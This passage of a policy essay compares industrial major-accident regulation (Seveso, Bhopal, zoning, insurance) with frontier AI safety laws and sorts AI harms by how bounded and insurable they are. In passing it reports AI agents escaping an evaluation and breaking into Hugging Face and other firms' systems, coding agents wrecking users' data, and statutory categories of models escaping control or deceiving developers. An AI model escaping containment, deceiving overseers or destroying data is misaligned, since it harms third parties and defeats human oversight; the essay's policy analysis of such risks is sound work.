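# Global and uninsurable AI harms compared with locally bounded industrial accidents

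## What industrial safety law assumes about place, neighbours and insurance

Industrial safety law covers plants where a single failure could kill people outside the site, such as chemical works, fuel depots and nuclear reactors. European law uses the term "major-accident hazards" for plants or substances that could cause a sudden release, fire or explosion on that scale. Most of these rules grew out of particular disasters over the past fifty years, and they assume that an accident starts at a known address, spreads a certain distance and harms the people who live or work within that distance.

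Since 2025, legislators in the United States and Europe have been introducing safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These laws borrow one of the main tools of industrial regulation, a safety document that the company writes about itself. Legislators could also borrow others, such as buffer zones, public hearings and compulsory insurance. Whether those would work depends on whether an AI harm has a footprint, a set of people and places that one event can harm and that somebody can identify beforehand. Some AI harms have one, but it is much less clear whether the harms that worry legislators most do.

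### Two accidents and the rules that followed

On 10 July 1976 a reactor at the ICMESA chemical plant in Meda, north of Milan, overheated and vented a cloud that carried dioxin over the neighbouring town of Seveso. The company took more than a week to tell the authorities what the cloud contained. Officials then divided the area into zones by contamination level, moved more than 700 people out of the worst zone and ordered the slaughter of tens of thousands of animals. Nobody died immediately. About two hundred people, most of them children, developed chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease that dioxin causes.

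The accident at Bhopal, in central India, was far worse. On the night of 2 to 3 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a pesticide ingredient, at a plant owned by the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The tank heated up, and some forty tonnes of toxic gas drifted over the crowded settlements beside the plant. Early official counts put the deaths in the low thousands, and later estimates are several times higher. Hundreds of thousands more people were injured, and their compensation claims were in American and Indian courts for years. Few of the people living nearby knew what chemicals the plant stored or what to do if there was a leak.

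The European Community responded to Seveso with a directive in 1982 and tightened it after Bhopal. Seveso II replaced it in 1996 and added requirements on safety management, emergency plans and land-use planning, according to *Major Accident Hazards*, a summary on the Irish law blog legalblog.ie. Seveso III, the version now in force, dates from 2012. In the United States, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires plants to disclose their hazardous chemicals to local emergency planners and residents. India's Public Liability Insurance Act of 1991 requires owners who handle hazardous substances to buy insurance that pays victims a set relief without proof of fault.

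### The operator's own report, and what holds it up

The central document in the European system is a safety report produced by the operator. Article 10 of *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) requires one for every "upper-tier" site, meaning a site with the larger quantities of dangerous substances. The operator has to demonstrate in the report that it has identified how a major accident could happen, taken the necessary measures against one, and put a prevention policy and a management system into effect. A public authority examines the report, gives the operator its conclusions and can prohibit the site from opening or continuing to run.

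Companies write their own safety reports because regulators cannot draft a separate rule for every reactor and storage tank, and the engineers on site know the process better than any inspector will. But an operator has reasons to leave out the scenario that would cost most to prevent, or to dismiss it as not credible. Industrial law therefore backs up the report with outside safeguards, each of which works only if somebody can name certain things before the accident.

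Planners keep new housing, schools and busy roads away from hazardous plants, so that few people are exposed if every safeguard inside the fence fails. They take an accident scenario, work out how far the gas or blast would carry, and draw a line on a map at that distance. This method requires a fixed site to measure from and a release with limited reach.

The European Union directive requires that everyone likely to suffer in a major accident at an upper-tier site regularly receive clear information on how to behave, "without having to request it". This is possible only if someone knows which households to contact and has useful advice to give them, such as to stay indoors and shut the windows.

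The directive lets the public concerned comment on new sites and on major changes to old ones, and American nuclear licensing lets people with a sufficient interest, usually neighbours, apply to join the case as parties. An authority can offer these rights only if it can tell before the decision who might be harmed by it. It also helps greatly if those people live under the same government.

Rules on liability cover are less uniform. Seveso III contains no general duty to insure. Nuclear law goes much further. In most countries with reactors, the operator must pay for an accident whether or not it was careless, victims claim against the operator alone, and the operator must hold insurance or other funds up to a set sum. This arrangement requires a single recognised operator and a figure for the largest credible loss, or at least a ceiling on what the operator owes, because no insurer can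 cover an unlimited loss.

Industrial safety law assumes that the operator, the site, the people at risk and the largest credible loss can all be identified beforehand. This was never entirely true, even in industry. At Bhopal, the American parent company denied that it had run the plant, many of the victims lived in informal settlements, and the harm exceeded any sum that anyone had set aside. Two years later, the reactor at Chernobyl spread fallout over countries whose citizens had had no say over the plant. These assumptions fit a chlorine works well and a large reactor less well, so AI is not the only technology that fits them poorly.

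### What frontier AI law requires in late 2026

The AI counterpart of the safety report is the safety framework, a frontier developer's written plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. Several companies published such plans before any law required them to.

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the background. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework that covers how they decide whether a model could contribute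 to a catastrophe, what they do if it could, how they protect the model's weights (the trained numbers that make the model work) from theft, and how they manage models used only in-house. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and send that office regular summaries of the risks from in-house use.

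New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same core. According to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and the amended one on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives responsibility for it to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, so it is a registration rather than a licence. Penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and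 the act gives victims no right to sue under it.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires a yearly independent audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no such requirement. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties do not begin until 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other, the fee may not depend on the findings, and the auditor sees the unredacted documents. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor judges whether the company has complied with the act's section on frameworks and publication, which includes the duty to follow its own framework, but not whether that framework is good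 or the model is safe.

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union has required providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice commit to meeting those duties through a written safety framework. Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

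No US federal statute does anything comparable. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary (CBS News, *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal*). The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, whose July version would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). One of its two lead authors is now rewriting it so that it would not override stricter state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

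Like Seveso III, the three state laws require a self-written report, but they include very little of the oversight that supports it. No state authority examines a framework before a model is released, and none can forbid a release because the framework is poor. The Commission's powers are closer to those of a Seveso authority. Location plays almost no role in these AI rules, and California and Illinois bar their cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. In industrial law, a national or regional regulator normally holds the main power over a plant, but the neighbouring town often still has a say through land-use planning and consultation.

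The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a respectable case for starting with publication, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Like the old argument for letting chemical operators write their own reports, this assumes that the company knows its process best. That assumption looked shaky in early November 2026. The Commission had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had got out of their test environments and into other companies' systems. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and that her staff had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

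### Diffuse, global, catastrophic, uninsurable

A harm can be diffuse, global, catastrophic or uninsurable without having the other three properties. People who argue that industrial rules cannot work for AI tend to describe AI harms as all four, often together.

A diffuse harm is spread so thinly that no single person loses much. Suppose a fault in an AI system at a regional electricity company burns out one ten-dollar phone charger in each of 200,000 homes. The damage totals $2 million, all in one region, and an ordinary liability policy could cover it. Hardly any household would bother to sue.

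In a global harm, a single event affects people in many countries. For example, an AI agent might escape from a test and break into the servers of twelve companies in twelve countries, each of which spends $100,000 on the clean-up. Each company would know what it lost, and the total would be a modest $1.2 million. Cyber insurers already sell cover for break-ins of this size, unless the policy excludes AI.

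The state AI laws set a rough threshold for catastrophic harm of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. An airliner crash with 200 people on board far exceeds that threshold, but the wreck lies in one place, most or all of the dead are on the passenger list, and insurers have paid for such crashes for decades.

A risk is uninsurable when private insurers cannot price it or could not pay the claims. Even a loss that falls on a single family can be uninsurable. If a house at the edge of an eroding cliff will fall into the sea within a few years, a premium that reflected the risk would be close to the value of the house, so no insurer will offer a policy that anyone would buy.

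An engineered pandemic that began with help from an AI model could be diffuse, global, catastrophic and uninsurable at once, which is probably why these properties get treated as one. But each weakens different safeguards against industrial accidents. Diffuse harm weakens hearings and lawsuits, because nobody has enough at stake to take part. When harm is global, planners cannot draw a boundary around the area at risk, and no single government can hear everyone affected. Catastrophic harm can exceed everything the company owns, leaving most of a court's award unpaid. If the risk is uninsurable, no insurer will pay the claims or have a financial reason to inspect the company. A rule that fails for one of these reasons may still work well for harms without that property.

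Borrowing from industrial law therefore starts with sorting AI harms by whom they affect and how large the losses can be. The next step is to assess the law's tools one at a time: keeping people away from the hazard, telling them about it, and giving them a say before approval. After that come laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which are local sites whose accidents could spread worldwide, and then the duties governments owe one another when a hazard crosses a border. The remaining questions are whether insurers will cover AI harms and police the companies they cover, who pays for losses above the insurers' limits, and how victims in other countries get compensation. The answers make it possible to separate the industrial rules that can be applied to AI from those that need a replacement.

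## Sorting AI harms by who is hit and how large the loss can be

AI harms are harder to sort than those of a chlorine plant, because a single model, sold as one product, can misquote an air fare, defame a small business and help someone plan a biological attack.

Three questions, taken in order, sort most cases into four outcomes.

1. Can anyone state a credible ceiling on what one event could cost? If not, the harm is a catastrophe without a practical upper limit.
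2. If there is a ceiling, could one fault in a model hit many separate victims at about the same time? If so, the result is many bounded losses with a shared cause, which insurers call correlated losses.
3. If only one victim or a handful lose anything, must they seek payment from an AI company with which they have no contract? If so, it is harm to a stranger. If not, it is one bounded loss.

A loss is "bounded" if somebody could state its largest credible size beforehand, even if that size is enormous. Whether a loss is bounded comes first in the order because an unbounded loss rules out the most tools, including insurance.

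Much of industrial safety law grew out of the question of whether the people harmed have a contract with the company. A factory's workers and customers have agreements with it, and they can bargain or at least leave. People living nearby have no such agreement, and warning leaflets, public consultations and the duty to pay without proof of fault exist largely for them. So the AI harms that most resemble a chemical accident are those that fall on people who have no agreement with the company responsible, even when the sums are small.

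### Where the known cases fall

In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger, Jake Moffatt, CAD 812, including interest and fees. The chatbot on the airline's website had told him that he could buy a ticket after his grandmother's death and claim the bereavement discount later, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and treated the chatbot as part of the website. Moffatt had a contract with the airline, and existing law was enough to decide the case.

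The fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm, belongs in the same group, although the loss was some forty thousand times larger. Early in 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office joined a video call with deepfakes of the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues, and sent the fraudsters about $25 million. This classification is arguable because Arup had no contract with whoever made the deepfake software. But Arup could try to recover the money from the thieves, the banks and any crime insurance it held, as it would after an ordinary fraud, so this was a single, bounded loss.

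Some AI harms fall on third parties. *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, in The Decoder, reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, is suing Google for at least $110 million, alleging that the AI-written summary in Google's search results spread false statements about it. No court has tested that sum. Wolf River never asked Google to describe it and had no terms to negotiate. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%.

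The most alarming harm to a stranger so far came from a test. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in the evaluation had joined the attack. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and a US senator opened an inquiry.

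Much like the family across the road, Hugging Face had no warning before a process on another company's premises harmed it. But no planner could have drawn a map beforehand with Hugging Face inside the danger zone. The harm could also easily have spread from one victim to thousands if the agents had corrupted the models that many companies download from Hugging Face.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement of 2025 belongs with the many bounded losses because one cause produced about half a million claims, each small and easy to price. Anthropic had downloaded pirated copies of books, and it agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The cause was a decision about data rather than a fault in a model, and the authors were third parties. Anthropic paid from its own balance sheet, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and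 Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

No fault in an AI model is publicly known to have caused thousands of large losses at once. The nearest precedent is a failure of ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct cost to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. A model that thousands of businesses have built into their products could fail in the same way. According to The Decoder, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million but could not cope with a thousand or ten thousand claims that all stemmed from the same AI company's mistake. Ten thousand claims of $1 million each would total $10 billion.

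The remaining category is catastrophe with no practical upper limit on losses, and it has no recorded cases. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the recent run of escaped test agents, AI-assisted espionage and coding agents that wrecked their users' data has caused neither mass casualties nor billions of dollars in destruction. It is hard to know how much weight to give this record.

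### What the incident counts measure

Several organisations count AI incidents, and their counts are rising steeply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year before 2022. Human editors check each submission to that database, which improves quality but lowers the count. The OECD's monitor, which collects incidents automatically from news reports in many languages, reached a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026.

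As of March 2026, the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports describing 1,366 separate incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Famous incidents generate many articles, so a newspaper that mistook the number of reports for the number of incidents would give a figure about four times too high.

Allmendinger and colleagues merged the OECD monitor with the AI Incident Database and a third collection, removed duplicates, and counted each harmful event or continuing episode once, together with any lawsuits that followed. This gave 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. A language model did most of the classifying, and its labels agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 100. About 43% of the incidents involved deliberate misuse, such as scams and deepfakes. In 1,706 of those 3,828 misuse cases, the records did not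 identify any company that had supplied or deployed the AI. Industrial liability rules start from an identifiable operator, so this gap matters for anyone hoping to apply them to AI.

Misuse also leads in a smaller collection, the MIT AI Incident Tracker. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses the tracker's export of 10 June 2026, which held 1,498 incidents. Of these, 567 involved malicious actors, 314 were failures or limitations of the AI system, and 243 concerned discrimination or toxic content. The tracker rates severity only by rank, from minor towards severe. Because the ranks do not show how many moderate incidents equal a severe one, they cannot be used to calculate a total or average loss.

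Whether a harm gets into an incident database depends heavily on what kind of harm it is. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters: somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record that survives, and pass it to someone who reports it, and then the report has to be picked up for the database and fit its definitions. The losses compound from one filter to the next. If, for illustration, a dramatic, obvious harm had a 90% chance of getting through each filter and a slow, diffuse one had a 50% chance, about 53% of the dramatic harms would reach the database but under 2% of the slow ones. If the two kinds were equally common, the database would contain about 34 dramatic harms for every slow one.

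Research on children shows the same bias. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related incidents, warns that incident records favour acute and legally visible events, while growing dependence on a chatbot or gradual emotional harm rarely produces anything a journalist can report. Such harms may well be bounded for each child, but nobody knows the total across all children.

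Companies supply very little of this information. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risk disclosures that the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Filings made before the incident had warned of the relevant type of risk for 62% of system failures, but for only 1% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. Investors care about harms that lead to lawsuits and fines, and harms spread across a whole public rarely give any one person a legal claim.

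Lawsuits are an imperfect alternative, though a court file does name the parties and often a sum. CSIS cites figures from Testudo Global, a specialist AI insurer, which show American lawsuits over generative AI growing by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in 2025 alone. Growth rates that high usually start from a small base, and Testudo sells insurance against the lawsuits it is counting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that filing rates also reflect how the legal market responds to AI as much as they reflect harm. A lawyer needs a defendant who can pay, and the typical victim of a deepfake scam, unlike Wolf River, has none to sue.

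Most recorded AI harms are bounded, and many resemble ordinary cases of fraud or libel. But the counts leave out much of the diffuse harm, and they cannot include kinds of events that have not happened yet.

### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

The AI laws set their own line between ordinary and catastrophic harm. California's definition is the model for the others, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an online archive of AI legislation, gives it in full. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property or loss of it, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

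- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and harm from information that was publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

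The casualty figure was a drafting choice. An earlier version of the California bill set it at more than 100 people, according to a committee analysis from the California Assembly. New York's first version of the RAISE Act used 100 or more and covered only weapons and autonomous conduct, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act adopts California's wording (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The billion-dollar damage figure hardly changed across these versions. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but not the casualty and damage figures, so inflation will slowly lower the damage threshold in real terms.

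Bhopal far exceeded the threshold of 50 deaths but not the threshold of $1 billion in losses. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government in 1989 for $470 million, although that would be more than $1 billion after adjusting for inflation since then. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico exceeded the financial threshold but not the one for deaths. The explosion on the rig in April 2010 killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP, which owned most of the well, eventually put its own costs at about $65 billion.

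Both disasters were still industrial in scale. Each had a site, an operator and a physical limit (forty tonnes of gas in one case, the oil in one reservoir in the other). BP paid for its spill over years and stayed in business. A harm can therefore exceed the threshold in the AI laws by a factor of 65 and remain bounded. The threshold separates large harms from small ones, so passing it does not make a harm global or uninsurable. If an unsupervised AI agent carried out a cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage to one port, the attack would be catastrophic under California's act, but to an insurer the loss would look much like one from a bad hurricane.

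The threshold can also miss a billion-dollar harm. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement exceeded it, but the case was about a company copying books, not a model doing any of the three things on the list. The act also doesn't define "single incident". A thousand unrelated thefts of $2 million each by unsupervised AI agents would be a thousand incidents, each far below the threshold. If one fault in one model led its agents to commit the same thefts in an afternoon, they might count as a single incident worth $2 billion. Whether the law covers the damage could therefore depend on whether a court counts incidents by the fault or by the losses.

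The line also affects what the authorities learn. Under Seveso III, a European government must report a chemical accident to the European Commission if it kills one person, puts one neighbour in hospital for a day or does €500,000 of damage outside the site. California requires reports of any death or bodily injury that results from loss of control of a model or theft of its weights. But a break-in that injures nobody appears to be reportable only if the damage reaches the catastrophic level, or if the model deceived its developer to get round its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion may or may not meet that last condition. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services will summarise the reports for legislators each year, and the summary could be nearly empty even in a year with many intrusions.

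Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government stop a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk above $1 billion or 50 casualties and a federal judge agreed, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. California uses the same thresholds to decide what a company has to write about. The draft bill would use them to decide when the government may act, so a risk of forty deaths, or of $900 million in damage to hospitals, would not be enough. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act.

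### Whether most AI harm is ordinary

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case that AI harms are of a familiar kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They mainly argue that a model's abilities do harm or good only once people use them, and that organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which gives hospitals, banks and their regulators years to find and fix failures. Narayanan and Kapoor would put defences against misuse close to the victim. A request for a polite email does not reveal whether the email is a fraud, but a bank's payment checks and a company's mail filter can often detect one. They regard an AI that escapes human control as the most speculative of the risks, and would rather spend money on resilience,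 which helps against many kinds of trouble, than on rules built around that risk.

Insurance lawyers writing in Bloomberg Law lean the same way. Their article, *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, says most AI events "could be severe without being catastrophic". Their examples are an agent that makes unauthorised transactions, a robot that injures workers, and an AI-enabled cyberattack that spreads through a shared supplier, which is the correlated case. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used insurers' public statements to compare 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that only one problem was new in kind, the failure of a widely used model that hits many policyholders at once. Much of the rest was ordinary liability involving a new tool. However, their list covers only threats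 that insurers and security specialists already discuss, so it would not include an engineered pandemic.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired with nominees from some thirty governments, gives more space to catastrophic scenarios. It covers AI help with biological and chemical weapons, AI-enabled cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Its evidence on weapons is indirect but hard to dismiss. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that a new model would give a novice real help with such weapons. The experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control is, and judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities.

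The report came out in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face intrusion, which both camps can cite as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on slow adoption to limit harm, but these agents did their damage during testing, before any customer had adopted them. In the argument's favor, the victim detected the intrusion, it ended within days, and OpenAI contained the agents once it knew they were its own, so they were far from unstoppable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears something much closer to an unstoppable system. In September he warned that AI agents acting together might seize "the entire internet" within a year, and perhaps in as little as six months, CNA reported. His company sells such agents, which gives him both better information than most people and an interest in making them sound powerful.

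Nobody can put an upper limit on the losses in either scenario. Unlike a toxic cloud, which thins out as it travels, a pathogen reproduces as it spreads. The International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid-19, a pandemic that did not involve AI, cost the world economy more than $12 trillion in lost output.

The two camps can agree on every recorded incident and still disagree about what matters, because the most frequent harms may not account for most of the expected loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every year AI causes 1,000 bounded losses of $1 million each, and that there is also a 1-in-200 chance each year of an AI catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The bounded losses total $1 billion a year, while the expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 trillion divided by 200, or $5 billion a year.

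| | Events per year | Expected loss per year | Share of events | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded losses of $1 million | 1,000 | $1 billion | over 99.999% | 17% |
| Catastrophe of $1 trillion | 0.005 | $5 billion | under 0.001% | 83% |

In this imaginary world, nearly all AI harms are ordinary, but most of the expected damage comes from catastrophe. People there would probably see only ordinary harms for a long time, since there is a 95% chance that ten years pass without the catastrophe, with a loss of exactly $1 billion in each.

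The result depends almost entirely on the 1 in 200 probability. At 1 in 1,000, the catastrophe and the ordinary losses would each contribute $1 billion a year. At 1 in 10,000, the catastrophe would add only $100 million, and the ordinary losses would be ten times as large. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the calculation but use a far smaller probability. They have also argued that forecasters' estimates of such probabilities are too unreliable to base policy on, a fair objection that applies equally to 1 in 200 and 1 in 10,000.

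The incident record can't settle how likely a catastrophe is. About four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If the yearly chance of catastrophe had been 1 in 200, there would still have been a 98% chance of getting through those four years without one. At the usual 95% standard of confidence, four years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly chances above roughly one in two. The risk is also unlikely to have stayed constant while the models improved so much.

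Expected loss is an imperfect guide too, because a dollar lost in a catastrophe counts the same as any other dollar. If a thousand businesses lose $1 million each, most can claim on insurance, sue or absorb the loss. After a $1 trillion loss, there may be nobody left with the money to pay. This is a reason to give catastrophe more weight than the 83% in the table, but it doesn't help estimate the probability of one.

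Legislators can choose rules for the other three outcomes without waiting for an answer. Court files and incident databases, though incomplete, already justify rules on who compensates third parties like Wolf River, and the CrowdStrike failure is reason enough to ask how many businesses depend on one model. Only rules aimed at harms with no upper limit need a basis other than past losses, such as pre-release tests of what a model can do. Industrial regulators have had to work that way too. Too few reactors have melted down to estimate the risk from past accidents, so nuclear engineers estimate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. AI developers have no comparable set of component failure rates.

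## Keeping people away from the hazard

Once engineers have estimated how often a storage tank might burst, planners can decide what to allow around it. The European Union (1996) introduced land-use rules in Seveso II in response to Bhopal and to an accident in Mexico City, where a gas depot exploded in November 1984 and killed about 500 people. The nearest houses were little more than 100 metres away. Article 13 of Seveso III now requires governments to control where new hazardous sites go, how existing ones change, and what is built nearby. Governments must also maintain "appropriate safety distances" in the long term, but the article doesn't define the phrase. If an existing site is too close to its neighbours, its operator must take additional technical measures. Britain has kept these policies since leaving the EU, according to its safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

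### Drawing the line on the map

HSE usually draws three zones around a hazardous site or pipeline. For a chemical site, it uses local weather data and the largest quantity of each substance that the operator has consent to store, even if the site usually holds less. It then calculates the yearly chance that a typical resident would receive a "dangerous dose", an exposure that would severely distress everyone, put some people in hospital and kill about 1%. That chance is 10 in a million at the edge of the inner zone, 1 in a million at the edge of the middle zone and 0.3 in a million at the edge of the outer zone.

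HSE's advice on a planning application depends on the zone and on who would use the building.

| Proposed development | Inner zone | Middle zone | Outer zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | No objection | No objection | No objection |
| Houses | Advises against | No objection | No objection |
| Primary school, old people's home | Advises against | Advises against | No objection |
| Large hospital, football ground | Advises against | Advises against | Advises against |

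The local council makes the decision and can overrule HSE. HSE may ask the government to take over the case but very rarely does. HSE ignores older buildings closer to the hazard, so cottages beside the fence do not justify a new estate behind them. Government guidance also tells councils to watch for developers who split a big scheme into small applications to stay below the size at which councils must consult HSE.

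The Netherlands limits the public's individual risk to one in a million. Individual risk is the yearly chance that an accident kills a person who stays at a given spot all year without protection. To calculate it, an analyst lists the credible accidents at the site, multiplies the yearly frequency of each by the share of people at that spot it would kill, and adds up the results.

A hypothetical plant has one credible accident, a toxic release expected once in 10,000 years. The release would kill 10% of the people 200 metres away and 0.1% of those 1 kilometre away.

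- At 200 metres the individual risk is 1/10,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 100,000 a year.
- At 1 kilometre it is 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10 million a year.

The first figure is ten times the Dutch limit and the second is a tenth of it, so the line for new homes runs somewhere in between. If the share killed falls tenfold with every 400 metres, it reaches 1% at 600 metres, where the risk is one in a million. If the share falls quickly at first and more slowly further out, the line could be nearer 450 metres. If poor maintenance made the release ten times as likely, the line would move out to a kilometre.

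These assumptions have caused trouble in practice. *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning*, by van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, describes how the Dutch government made a single program compulsory because consultants using different software had got significantly different answers in a benchmark exercise. Such differences matter a great deal to someone whose land lies between two versions of the line.

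Individual risk ignores how many people are at a spot, so a cottage and a tower block at the same distance get the same figure. Regulators therefore also look at societal risk, the yearly chance that one accident kills at least a given number of people. Dutch authorities must justify any change in it. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) found European practice converging on a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for an accident that kills one person, tightening a hundredfold each time the deaths rise tenfold. The limit is thus 1 in 100,000 a year for ten deaths and 1 in 10 million a year for a hundred.

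Long-standing American rules also set zones around nuclear reactors. The operator controls an exclusion area around the reactor and can order anyone out of it. A low-population zone surrounds that area, and the nearest town of more than about 25,000 people must be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as the zone's outer edge. Emergency planners prepare to evacuate or shelter people within about 10 miles of the reactor, and to control food and water within about 50 miles. Even for reactors, governments have disagreed about the right distance. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan evacuated people within 20 kilometres, while the American government told its own citizens to stay 80 kilometres away.

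### Enschede and Toulouse

On 13 May 2000 a fireworks depot in Enschede, in the east of the Netherlands, caught fire and blew up. The accident killed 23 people, injured about 950 and destroyed some 400 homes, many of them in the streets beside the depot. Estimates put the damage at about a billion guilders, or €450 million. The owners were storing heavier fireworks than their permit allowed, so a safe distance calculated from the permit would have been too short.

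On 21 September 2001, about 300 tonnes of ammonium nitrate exploded in a warehouse at the AZF fertiliser plant in Toulouse. The explosion killed 31 people, most of them on the site, injured thousands more and damaged more than 25,000 homes. The plant had opened outside the city in the 1920s, but the city later expanded to reach it, and by 2001 a psychiatric hospital and a secondary school stood close by. The operator's safety study had concentrated on leaks of toxic gas and had not considered an explosion in that warehouse.

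France responded in 2003 with a law that led to about 400 local plans for the land around its most dangerous industrial sites. In the most exposed areas, the authorities can expropriate homes. In the next band, owners can require the authorities to buy their homes, at a price that isn't reduced because of the danger. Further away, owners may have to strengthen their windows and walls. By default, the state, the operator and the local councils each pay a third of the cost of these purchases. Many of the plans took a decade or more to agree. The AZF plant never reopened, and its parent company, Total, paid roughly €2 billion in compensation.

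Keeping the land around the Toulouse plant empty would have cost very little before anyone built on it. Both accidents also show how much a safety distance depends on someone having correctly identified which accident could happen and what the site contains.

### What AI developers use in place of distance

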